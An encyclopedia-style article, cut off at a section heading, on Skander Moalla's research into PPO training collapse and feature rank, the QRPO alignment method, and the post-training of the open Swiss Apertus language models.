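# Skander Moalla's work on reinforcement learning and the alignment of the open Apertus language models

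## Moalla's background and the study of collapse in PPO, 2022 to 2024

Skander Moalla is a machine-learning researcher at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Moalla works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, and on post-training, which turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant. This work, most of it joint, includes a 2024 study of why PPO, a widely used training algorithm, can make the performance of the agent it trains collapse, and QRPO, a 2025 alignment method. Moalla also co-led the post-training of Apertus, a family of fully open Swiss language models.

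On a personal web page, Moalla lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science from Ecole Polytechnique in France (2017 to 2020) and a master's in computer science from Oxford (2021 to 2022), with a thesis on reinforcement learning under Mingfei Sun and Shimon Whiteson. Moalla began a doctorate at EPFL in September 2022, according to the profile page *Skander Moalla* from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. ELLIS gives the original topic as reinforcement learning for education, which involved simulating human students so that artificial teachers could practise on them. Under Caglar Gulcehre, who heads EPFL's CLAIRE lab, Moalla instead published work on how neural networks fare under long reinforcement learning, and then on language models. Moalla also held a student research post at Google DeepMind in Paris, with the team that post-trains the Gemma models, working on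 how to improve reinforcement learning by using diversity among sampled answers. ELLIS gives 31 August 2026 as the end date of the doctorate, and Moalla has advertised an interest in full-time positions from autumn 2026. EPFL's directory lists Moalla as a doctoral assistant in CLAIRE, and its entry for Gulcehre, which already records a 2026 graduate, includes Moalla among the current doctoral students.

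### Policies, rewards and post-training

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. In a video game, the state is the screen and the action is a joystick move. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the token probabilities gives π(y|x), the probability of a whole completion y given a prompt x. A reward model, a test suite or a judge then scores the completion.

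Reinforcement learning usually comes late in post-training. First comes supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. The second stage, preference alignment, raises the probability of completions that score well. The model as it stands before this second stage is the reference policy, and developers have a reason to keep the trained model near it: the reward is only a proxy for quality, and a model that maximises a proxy without restraint tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is to charge for the distance travelled:

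$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The objective is to find the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's own completions, of the logarithm of π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree. A completion that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference contributes ln 10, about 2.3, so its penalty is 2.3β. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) give this objective in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* as the simplified form of the common algorithms, including PPO.

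Algorithms differ in where the completions come from. Online data are sampled from the current model during training, so they always match the policy, but the model must generate text throughout the run. Off-policy data are generated beforehand by the reference model, and offline data come from other sources, such as stronger models. Both can be stored and reused, but they do not match the policy being trained. Much of Moalla's research concerns this mismatch, which occurs even in PPO, nominally an online algorithm.

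### How PPO limits its steps

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which predicts the return the actor will get from a given state. In each round, the actor collects a batch of experience. For each action, the algorithm computes an advantage Ψ_t, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. The algorithm then makes several passes, or epochs, over the same batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the rest.

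After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer quite the one that collected the data, and the further it moves the less the advantages can tell it. Earlier algorithms therefore confined each update to a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy within which an improvement on the batch should be a real improvement. PPO approximates this with a clipped objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t\Psi_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\Psi_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(A_t|S_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(A_t|S_t)}$$

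The ratio ρ_t is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an action with positive advantage had probability 0.20. Gradient steps raise the probability until it reaches 0.22. Past that point the clipped term is constant, so the sample contributes no gradient to raise the probability further.

A clipped sample has zero gradient, but its probability ratio can still move further past the limit. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so an update for one state also changes the probabilities in others, and the clipped sample has no gradient to counter that change. Wang and colleagues proved in 2020 that a clipped ratio will keep moving past its limit when the gradients of the unclipped samples point the same way as its own. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) cites the same work for the result that clipping does not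 bound the KL divergence. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another weakness, which is that the ratio for the one sampled action is a noisy estimate of how far the whole distribution has moved.

Wang and colleagues attributed the alignment of gradients to optimisation tricks and the optimiser's accumulated momentum, but gave no evidence that these cause it. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) proposed a different cause, the decay of the network's internal representation. Moalla and Miele wrote the paper with Daniil Pyatko and Gulcehre of EPFL and Razvan Pascanu of Google DeepMind. It appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

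### What happened to the agents

The representation here means the features: the activations of the network's last hidden layer, from which the output layer computes action probabilities. Run N states through a network whose last hidden layer has D neurons, and the features form an N × D matrix Φ with singular values σ₁ ≥ … ≥ σ_D. The feature rank is the smallest k for which

$$\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2\;>\;0.99\,\big(\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_D^2\big),$$

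that is, the number of directions needed to recover 99% of the variation. The Atari networks had 512 neurons in this layer. A rank of three would mean that three numbers carry nearly everything the network distinguishes about the screen. Several other definitions of rank are in use. Moalla and colleagues tracked five and found that they mostly moved together, with average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99.

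Loss of plasticity is a separate problem, in which a network that has trained for a long time can lose the ability to learn something new. Moalla and colleagues measured it by taking copies of the agent saved at different points in training and training each on the same new task, which was to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network within a fixed number of steps. The error remaining at the end is the capacity loss. If it is higher for later copies, the network has become harder to train.

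Reinforcement learning strains a network in both respects because it is non-stationary. As the policy improves, it visits different states, and the returns that the critic must predict change. Moalla and colleagues strengthened this effect by raising the number of epochs per batch, which exposes the agent more to each batch of old experience without changing the optimum that clipping allows. They also varied ε, but the speed of collapse did not change consistently with it. On Atari, they split each batch of 1,024 steps into minibatches of 256, which gave 16 gradient steps per batch at the standard four epochs and 32 at eight. They ran each configuration with five random seeds.

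| | Atari games | MuJoCo simulated robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Six, including Phoenix, NameThisGame and Gravitar | Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Hopper |
| Length of training | 100 million frames | 5 million frames |
| Epochs per batch | 4, 6, 8 | 10, 15, 20 |
| Feature rank of the actor declined | 5 of 6 games | 7 of 8 combinations of task and activation function |
| Performance collapsed | 3 of 6 games | 3 of 4 tasks |

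The norm of the pre-activations (the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function) grew steadily in every task. Rank eventually fell in most tasks, and more epochs sped up both changes. Capacity loss rose for both the actor and the critic, and the actor's rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Q*bert was the only Atari game where rank did not decline, except in one run that failed at the start. On Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the actor failed, so a failing critic does not explain the collapse.

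The extra epochs only made the collapse happen sooner. With the standard four epochs, agents on Phoenix also collapsed when training ran to 200 million frames. In a March 2025 post about a podcast appearance, Moalla described the paper as explaining why training an agent with PPO for too long makes it collapse. Moalla and colleagues reproduced the collapse in CleanRL, an independent implementation, to rule out a bug in their own code.

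The failed agents chose actions almost at random, with the same distribution whatever was on the screen. Their entropy was high, unlike in entropy collapse, a known failure in which a policy settles on one action too early and stops exploring. Nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, outputting zero for every state in the batch, so the action probabilities depended only on the output layer's constant bias term.

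### How the rank and the trust region fail together

PPO's clipping acts on one sampled state and action at a time. It therefore relies on updates computed on different states being roughly orthogonal, at least on average, so that they don't interfere with one another. This is plausible when the representation is rich. As neurons die and the rank falls, the feature vectors of different states become more nearly parallel, and so do the gradients computed from them, which is the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

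Moalla and colleagues isolated the effect in a toy case with two states x and y, two actions, and a last layer in which only one neuron is still alive. Each state's feature is then a single number, with φ(y) = αφ(x). The policy is a softmax over θ₁φ(s) and θ₂φ(s), and action a₁ has positive advantage in both states. An update on x raises the probability of a₁ in x. It also raises the probability of a₁ in y if α is positive, and lowers it if α is negative.

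For example, let φ(x) = 1, α = 3 and ε = 0.1, and start the probability of the good action at 0.5 in both states, so that each should stop at 0.55. State y responds three times as strongly and reaches this limit first. Its own gradient then vanishes, but the updates for x keep raising the probability in y. When the probability in x reaches 0.55, the probability in y is about 0.65 and its ratio is about 1.29, which differs from 1 by nearly three times the permitted 0.1. If α is negative, raising the probability in one state lowers it in the other, and one state can end up with a lower probability of the good action than it started with.

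The full-size agents behaved in line with this. While the representation was rich, its quality did not correlate significantly with the size of the clipping violations. Near collapse, which on Atari meant single-digit ranks, the ratios fell far below 1 − ε. The damage can then compound. As the rank falls, clipping no longer keeps an update for one state from changing the policy in others, so the policy makes larger uncontrolled changes, which degrade the representation further. By then the network has also lost the capacity to fit new targets, and PPO's gain on each batch shrinks towards zero, so the agent cannot recover through further training.

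The evidence for that loop is stronger in one direction than in the other. The toy case holds the features fixed, so it establishes that a collapsed representation breaks the trust region, and the Atari measurements are consistent with this. A broken trust region may plausibly damage the representation in turn, but the evidence is mainly that the two happen together. Moalla and colleagues limit their causal claim to the region around collapse, though they add that the representation deteriorates throughout training and that prevention has to start early.

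### Proximal Feature Optimization and other remedies

If the trouble starts in the features, constraining the features ought to help. Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

$$L^{\mathrm{PFO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \big\|\phi_\theta(S_t)-\phi_{\mathrm{old}}(S_t)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

Here φ stands for the pre-activations of the last hidden layer (a variant covers the earlier layers too). The penalty grows with the squared distance between the current network's features for a state and the old policy's. It acts before the activation function because a dead neuron passes no gradient back. Moalla and colleagues set its weight, without tuning, to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the PPO objective.

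They tried PFO where collapse had been worst, pooling fifteen runs per game. The norm of the pre-activations fell, fewer neurons died, capacity loss went down, rank went up, and clipping violations shrank. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, no run collapsed with PFO, and the best runs improved slightly. PFO gave the most consistent results of all the remedies in the paper. However, these results do not establish that better representations repaired the trust region, because PFO's penalty ties the features to those of the old policy and so also directly limits how far the policy can move.

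Letting the actor and critic share all layers but the last had mixed effects. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, sharing kept the rank low but workable and reduced collapse. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's representation collapsed and caused the actor's to collapse too. To test whether the rarity of rewards explained the difference, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there as well. They also tried resetting the Adam optimiser's running averages after each batch, and making one of those averages discount older values faster. Both changes raised the rank on Atari, but neither prevented collapse.

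### Does the finding carry over to language models?

These results come from small networks that play games or move simulated robots. The networks had no normalisation layers or weight decay, and none was a Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model has also been trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and a KL penalty often keeps it close to a fixed reference model. PPO's clipping instead compares the new policy with an old one that is itself updated during training. Moalla and colleagues say they do not know how far their results generalise. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full set of measurements (rank, capacity and clipping violations) on a language model during reinforcement learning, though several have tested parts of it.

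The closest study is by Nguyen and colleagues, who cite the 2024 paper. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with GRPO, a relative of PPO that keeps the clipping but drops the critic. Clipping violations stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on a separate set of answers that the base model had written before training. Each update also had a growing effect on problems outside its own batch, a sign that gradients were becoming more alike. This is close to the failure the toy case predicts, in models thousands of times larger. But the models did not collapse, and the main analysis does not measure feature rank. On the Minerva benchmark, the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at the first attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while the share it could solve at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9%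 to 60.7%.

Other work supports the link between reused data and lost plasticity. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025), two 3-billion-parameter models accumulated dormant neurons when trained with heavy reuse of data, and periodic resets limited the models' drift. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) studied continued pretraining, which involves no reward. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on one language after another and tested at intervals how well each could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got worse at learning it. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

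Clipping can also fail in language models for reasons unrelated to rank. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that clipping is asymmetric, because the objective uses the unclipped ratio when a token's probability has risen far above the limit and its advantage is negative. A clipping violation alone is therefore weak evidence that a language model's representation is decaying.

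The evidence on rank is contradictory. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report that a normalised rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 over four rounds of supervised finetuning while the model became worse at learning a new task. These figures deserve little weight, because they come from one sequence in one model family and the target score rises at every stage in the text but falls at one stage in the table. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, found the reverse with better controls. Repeatedly finetuning a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same eight examples left its loss on held-out text 75% higher than in a healthy run, and its effective rank nearly doubled, from 175 to 329. Too high a learning rate also damaged the model, but whether rank rose or fell in that case depended on which definition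 Wang used. Moalla and colleagues had encouraged researchers to monitor representations during PPO training. Anyone who applied that advice to finetuning a language model, and treated only a falling rank as a warning, would have judged Wang's most damaged model to be the healthiest.

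## Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, July 2025

PPO needs data from something close to the current policy, and the 2024 study showed how badly training can go when the data no longer match that policy. Other alignment methods don't have this requirement, because their target is the same whichever model wrote the training data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) proposed such a method, QRPO, which can also learn from the score of a single completion. Simon Matrenok and Moalla share first authorship of the paper, which appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

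### Why earlier methods needed pairs

PPO and GRPO use absolute rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, but they need online data, so engineers must run a text-generating copy of the model alongside the one in training. DPO, REBEL and SimPO can use stored data from any source, but they train the model only on comparisons between two completions of the same prompt.

The reason is a constant in the solution of the KL-regularised objective. For any one prompt, that objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π\*), where

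$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the optimal policy is π\*. It multiplies each completion's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward R, then divides by the partition function Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

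$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Knowing Z would make it possible to train on one completion at a time, because the reward minus β log Z determines how far that completion's log-probability should move. But Z is a sum over every text the model could write. It depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the equations for two completions of the same prompt cancels it. REBEL fits the resulting difference in rewards by regression, while DPO uses only which completion is better. SimPO also learns from preferences, but instead of comparing with the reference policy, it uses the completion's log-probability divided by its length, to discourage long answers.

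Subtraction also removes the absolute level of the rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewards of 0.95 and 0.90 have the same difference as rewards of 0.15 and 0.10, although a developer would probably want to make both completions more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. A model can fit a pair perfectly while making both completions less likely, and the probability they lose then goes to text that nobody has scored. Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work that observed this in DPO-like training. DPO also discards the size of the difference, because its label records only which completion won.

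### Making the partition function computable

On the web page for *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the three researchers call the argument from an infinite sum "a myth". Each text in the sum carries its reference probability as a weight, so Z is just an average over the reference policy's completions, and only their rewards matter:

$$Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

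Statisticians call this the moment generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β. One could try to estimate it from a sample of completions, but the exponential gives rare high rewards an enormous weight. Suppose rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. The average of e^{10r} then comes mostly from completions about ten standard deviations above the mean, which no realistic sample contains. Matrenok and colleagues derive the standard deviation of the estimate of β log Z from n samples as

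$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. A usable estimate would take about e^{100} samples per prompt, which they round to 10^40 (it is nearer 10^43). The difficulty depends on how small β is compared with the spread of the rewards. If β were half of σ, the corresponding number would be e^4, or about 55.

Someone who knows the distribution of the rewards can calculate Z exactly and needs no estimate. QRPO therefore replaces the original reward with one whose distribution is known in advance, the quantile reward:

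$$R_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\{R(x,y')\le R(x,y)\}.$$

This is the share of reference completions that score no higher than y. If y scores at least as well as 18 out of 20, its estimated quantile reward is 0.9. A tenth of the reference policy's completions always lie in the bottom tenth, half in the bottom half, and so on, so their quantile rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 as long as ties are rare. This holds for every prompt and every reward model. The partition function is then a simple integral:

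$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

Training minimises the squared distance between the log-probability ratio and its now computable target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right].$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of a completion at quantile q by e^{q/β}/Z. With β at 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and β log Z is about 0.77. The trained and reference policies are equal at the start of training, so their log-ratio is zero, and a completion gains probability only if its quantile reward exceeds 0.77.

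| Quantile reward | Optimal probability relative to the reference, QRPO at β = 0.1 | The same for best-of-11 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 3.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.77 | 1.0 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.07 times | 0.01 times |

The last column is there because Matrenok and colleagues interpret the QRPO optimum as an approximation to best-of-N sampling, which draws N completions from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. The matching N is 1/β + 1, which is 11 here. Earlier work on two methods, BOND and vBoN, had established that best-of-N is exactly optimal for the logarithm of the quantile reward. The two policies give good completions similar probabilities, but best-of-11 gives mediocre ones a lower probability than the QRPO optimum does.

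QRPO therefore maximises a completion's expected rank among the reference policy's answers, whereas the original objective maximises the expected reward itself. A completion slightly better than anything the reference policy writes gets the same quantile reward, 1, as one that is vastly better, and for small β neither can have a target probability above roughly 1/β times its reference probability. Developers can partly undo this by applying a function f to the quantile. Z then becomes the integral of e^{f(t)/β} from 0 to 1, which a computer can evaluate once for each β. Matrenok and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of increasing functions, the choice of f matters less as β shrinks. In preliminary experiments, taking the logarithm of the quantile did slightly worse than leaving it unchanged.

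### How many reference rewards it takes

Because QRPO has an exact formula for Z, it has to estimate the quantile instead. This requires n completions per prompt from the reference policy, each with a reward, before training. Developers can generate these in parallel and reuse them as training data. The error in an estimated quantile q has standard deviation √(q(1−q)/n), which is about 0.09 for q = 0.9 and n = 10. This is far smaller than the error in a sampled Z, but a small β magnifies it. Measured in log-probability, the target is off by about 0.95 when β is 0.1, and by about 32 when β is 0.003.

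The experiments fit this pattern. Matrenok and colleagues varied n, the number of reference rewards, while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On off-policy data, which the reference model had generated, performance rose steadily with n, and at β = 0.003 it took many reference rewards to approach the best results. On offline data from a stronger model, one to three were enough. Most good completions in such data score higher than nearly everything the reference model generates, so a few comparisons already place them near the top.

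### Experiments

The main experiments started from two models whose only post-training was supervised finetuning, Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. They used two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts with answers of mixed quality from many models. The reward model ArmoRM scored the completions. QRPO and REBEL trained on the scores, while DPO and SimPO trained on preferences, which in most settings came from the same scores.

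Matrenok and colleagues gave each algorithm the same tuning budget: three learning rates, three values of β, and six combinations of training data and extra finetuning. Over two models and two datasets, that makes 216 training runs per algorithm, and nine more on programming problems bring the total to 225. They picked the best checkpoint on validation prompts and reported its results on separate test prompts. For chat they also ran AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' preference for longer answers.

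| | Before alignment | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 18.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | **50.6** |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | **49.8** |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 27.6 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | **44.4** |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama, LeetCode (% of tests passed) | 20.9 | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | **32.7** |

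The first four rows are length-controlled win rates in per cent. QRPO leads clearly only on Llama. On Mistral it ties with the best baselines or beats them by less than half a point. Without length control it loses there, winning 46.6% of comparisons on Magpie-Air against 49.9% for SimPO and 49.8% for DPO. SimPO also reached a higher uncorrected ArmoRM reward than QRPO on Llama with UltraFeedback (0.1539 against 0.1504), even though QRPO trained on that reward.

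LeetCode, a collection of programming problems, is the better test of the paper's argument, because the share of tests passed is naturally an absolute score. QRPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on the test set. The evidence that absolute rewards help with code is suggestive at most, because that set has only about 110 problems and the two methods scored nearly the same on a validation set of similar size, at 31.6% and 31.7%.

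The paper attributes its error bars to three seeds, meaning that answers were sampled three times from each finished model. Repeating the training would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows how much the ranking would change from one training run to the next. DPO's best Llama models all used β = 0.01, the lowest value in its sweep, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap between DPO and QRPO. QRPO's best models on Magpie-Air also used the lowest β in its sweep.

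### The best chat results came from very small β

The chat runs used β between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the 0.1 of the worked example. The best Llama model on Magpie-Air used a β of 0.0003 and a single reference reward per prompt. With one reference reward, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training completion scored at least as well as one random answer from the reference model, and 0 otherwise. QRPO's signal in that run was therefore also a comparison, although the training data did not need to pair each completion with another.

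The targets are also extreme. A winning completion should become about 3,300 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a losing one should become less likely by a factor of e^{3325}. No model gets near that. At the start of training, the downward push on a losing completion is about 400 times as strong as the upward push on a winning one, so the model learns almost entirely by making worse answers less likely. Matrenok and colleagues say that this regime relies on the model generalising to better answers, with no control over where the probability goes. They saw fast early gains followed by sharp degradation, and the best checkpoint came from step 160 of 764.

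They consider such training unsuitable for large post-training pipelines, where uncontrolled changes could damage abilities that the training data don't cover. They recommend a larger β, around 0.1, and several rounds with fresh data and an updated reference policy. In theory, N rounds at β lead to the same policy as one round at β/N. But the proof assumes the reward stays fixed between rounds, and a quantile reward changes if developers recompute it against the new reference policy.

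QRPO has an advantage here because it predicts which probabilities should fall. On off-policy data the average quantile is 0.5, below the threshold at every β in the study, so an overall decline is expected. In one offline dataset, the chosen completions had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the threshold of 0.77 lies between them and, as predicted, the chosen completions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β of 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

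### Length bias

Models trained on preferences often learn to favour longer answers. The developers of ArmoRM trained it to resist this bias, and Matrenok and colleagues tested whether the correction is lost when ArmoRM's scores are converted to preferences. For each trained model, they compared the length of its answers, relative to reference answers to the same prompt, with the implicit reward β log(π_θ/π_ref), which measures what the policy has learned to favour. Among the best Llama models on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO favoured longer answers to a similar degree, although SimPO's were shorter on average. QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that converting scores to binary preferences discards the part of the score that corrects for length.

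A policy without this trend can still write long answers. On UltraFeedback, the QRPO Llama model won 65.6% of raw AlpacaEval comparisons but 49.8% after length control, a much larger drop than for any baseline, which suggests that its answers were long.

### Limits and later alternatives

Matrenok and colleagues did not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO, although it was meant to bring the kind of rewards those methods use to offline training. They restricted the study to offline and off-policy data and left online QRPO as an open question. They excluded DRO, a 2024 method that uses the same squared-error objective but learns Z with a second network, because it is more complex and had no public implementation. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The chat experiments used ArmoRM to provide the training signal, select checkpoints and produce part of the final scores, so AlpacaEval is the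 more independent check.

Discrete rewards are harder to handle. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Every correct answer has quantile 1, and at β = 0.1 the standard formula sets a target of ten times the reference probability, so correct answers would have a total probability of 300%. The paper includes a corrected Z for such cases, based on counting how often each reward occurs, which brings the total to about 90%. Matrenok and colleagues did not test this version. They treated the LeetCode pass rate as continuous, although it can also produce ties. If all the reference solutions to a problem fail every test, another solution that fails every test gets a quantile reward of 1, and QRPO raises its probability.

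Two papers from February 2026 handle Z differently. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* starts from the same regression but uses the latest version of the model as the reference at each step. It notes that estimating Z from a finite set of samples causes large error, and analyses another team's shortcut, which replaces β log Z with the average reward. The shortcut is simple and keeps the original reward, but it is inexact. Applied to quantile rewards at β = 0.1, it would lower the threshold from 0.77 to 0.5, so many mediocre completions would gain probability.

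*Beyond Normalization* (2026) deals with right-or-wrong rewards, for which Z is directly related to the share of a prompt's answers that the model gets right. The paper uses Z as a measure of difficulty to schedule training. QRPO's Z can't be used this way because it is the same for every prompt. An answer at the 90th percentile has the same target whether the reference model solves the problem nearly always or almost never.

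## Post-training the Apertus models, September 2025 to 2026

Two months after the QRPO paper, the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus (Latin for "open"), a pair of language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that it had aligned with QRPO. The larger model is nearly nine times the size of any in the original QRPO experiments. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built the models and published the training data, code and recipe along with the weights. The project's technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English.

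On a personal page, Moalla describes "co-leading the post-training" of the 70B model and building its offline post-training pipeline. The technical report lists Moalla in a core team of 17 and among 35 post-training contributors, in alphabetical order and without individual tasks. Eight people are on both lists, which is consistent with a shared lead but does not establish who led. Simon Matrenok, Moalla's co-first author on QRPO, is also among the 35, and Caglar Gulcehre was an adviser. EPFL's directory gives Moalla a second post as doctoral assistant in the Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, whose head, Martin Jaggi, leads Apertus with Antoine Bosselut and Imanol Schlag.

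### Supervised finetuning

The team went through eight versions of the finetuning data, testing each on its benchmarks. The final mixture looks like this:

| Category | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual conversation and instructions | 1,432,107 | 34.2% |
| Regional and low-resource languages | 943,427 | 22.5% |
| Finance and web (one dataset, The Tome) | 544,975 | 13.0% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 485,526 | 11.6% |
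| General instructions | 400,364 | 9.6% |
| Code and function calling | 377,688 | 9.0% |
| Total | 4,184,087 | 100% |

The text of the technical report gives a total of about 3.8 million, but the category sizes in the same passage add up to nearly 4.6 million. The table is the safest source because its rows add up to its total.

More than half of the examples are in the two language categories. Automatic language identification found 149 languages in the post-training data, but they are unevenly represented. Two datasets, SmolTalk2 conversations in eight languages and a multilingual set of questions about Wikipedia, supply 52% of the mixture. African languages have 7,339 examples, or 0.2%.

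Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The team assembled about 46,000 Romansh training examples: dictionary entries to translate in both directions; sentences paired with German, French, Italian or English; and exercises in telling the varieties apart. Hernández-Cano and colleagues believe this is the largest Romansh resource for training language models.

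The team also removed training examples that resembled benchmark questions. They first flagged any example that shared eight consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt, then discarded it if the matching stretches covered more than half of that prompt. This caught hundreds of translated problems that would have inflated the multilingual scores. For example, one training example and its matching benchmark prompt both asked for the same fraction to be simplified, one in English and the other in Urdu.

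### Choosing two completions for each prompt

For preference alignment, the team started with a public collection of prompts that the Allen Institute for AI had assembled for its OLMo 2 models. It separated out the prompts on controversial topics, added more from two other collections, and scored the resulting 72,698 prompts by a separate method. There were 380,537 prompts on standard topics.

Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen models, with 14, 32 and 72 billion, each wrote two answers to each of these standard prompts. One answer used the model's default instructions and the other an instruction to be truthful, helpful or honest. The largest Qwen model wrote an eleventh answer in a persona based on the project's charter of principles. The finetuned Apertus model, which serves as the reference policy, then wrote ten more. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter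 reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored all 21 completions per prompt, about eight million in total.

For training, the team kept only two completions per prompt, one that scored higher than all ten reference answers and one that scored below their 20th percentile. In preliminary experiments, the quality of the completions had made little difference within a reasonable range, though the extremes had a slight advantage. The rule also ensured that the data contained both strong answers from other models and weaker ones from Apertus itself.

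QRPO was designed to learn from absolute scores, but this choice gave it a nearly binary signal, removing most of the information that distinguishes it from a method based on pairs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the definition of the quantile reward. The first completion beats all ten reference answers, so its reward is always 1, while the second completion's reward can only be 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

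The label of 1 is also coarse. A completion at the 90th percentile of the reference policy's answers will outscore all ten random reference answers about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It then gets the same reward as a completion far better than anything Apertus could write.

QRPO's remaining advantage is its fixed threshold, under which the good completion should gain probability and the bad one should lose it. DPO, which the team used on the same pairs for comparison, has no such targets. QRPO also suited the project because it needs only a ranking against the reference answers, so the team could use the same algorithm with a reward model on standard topics and a language model as judge on controversial ones.

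### Dividing β by the length of the answer

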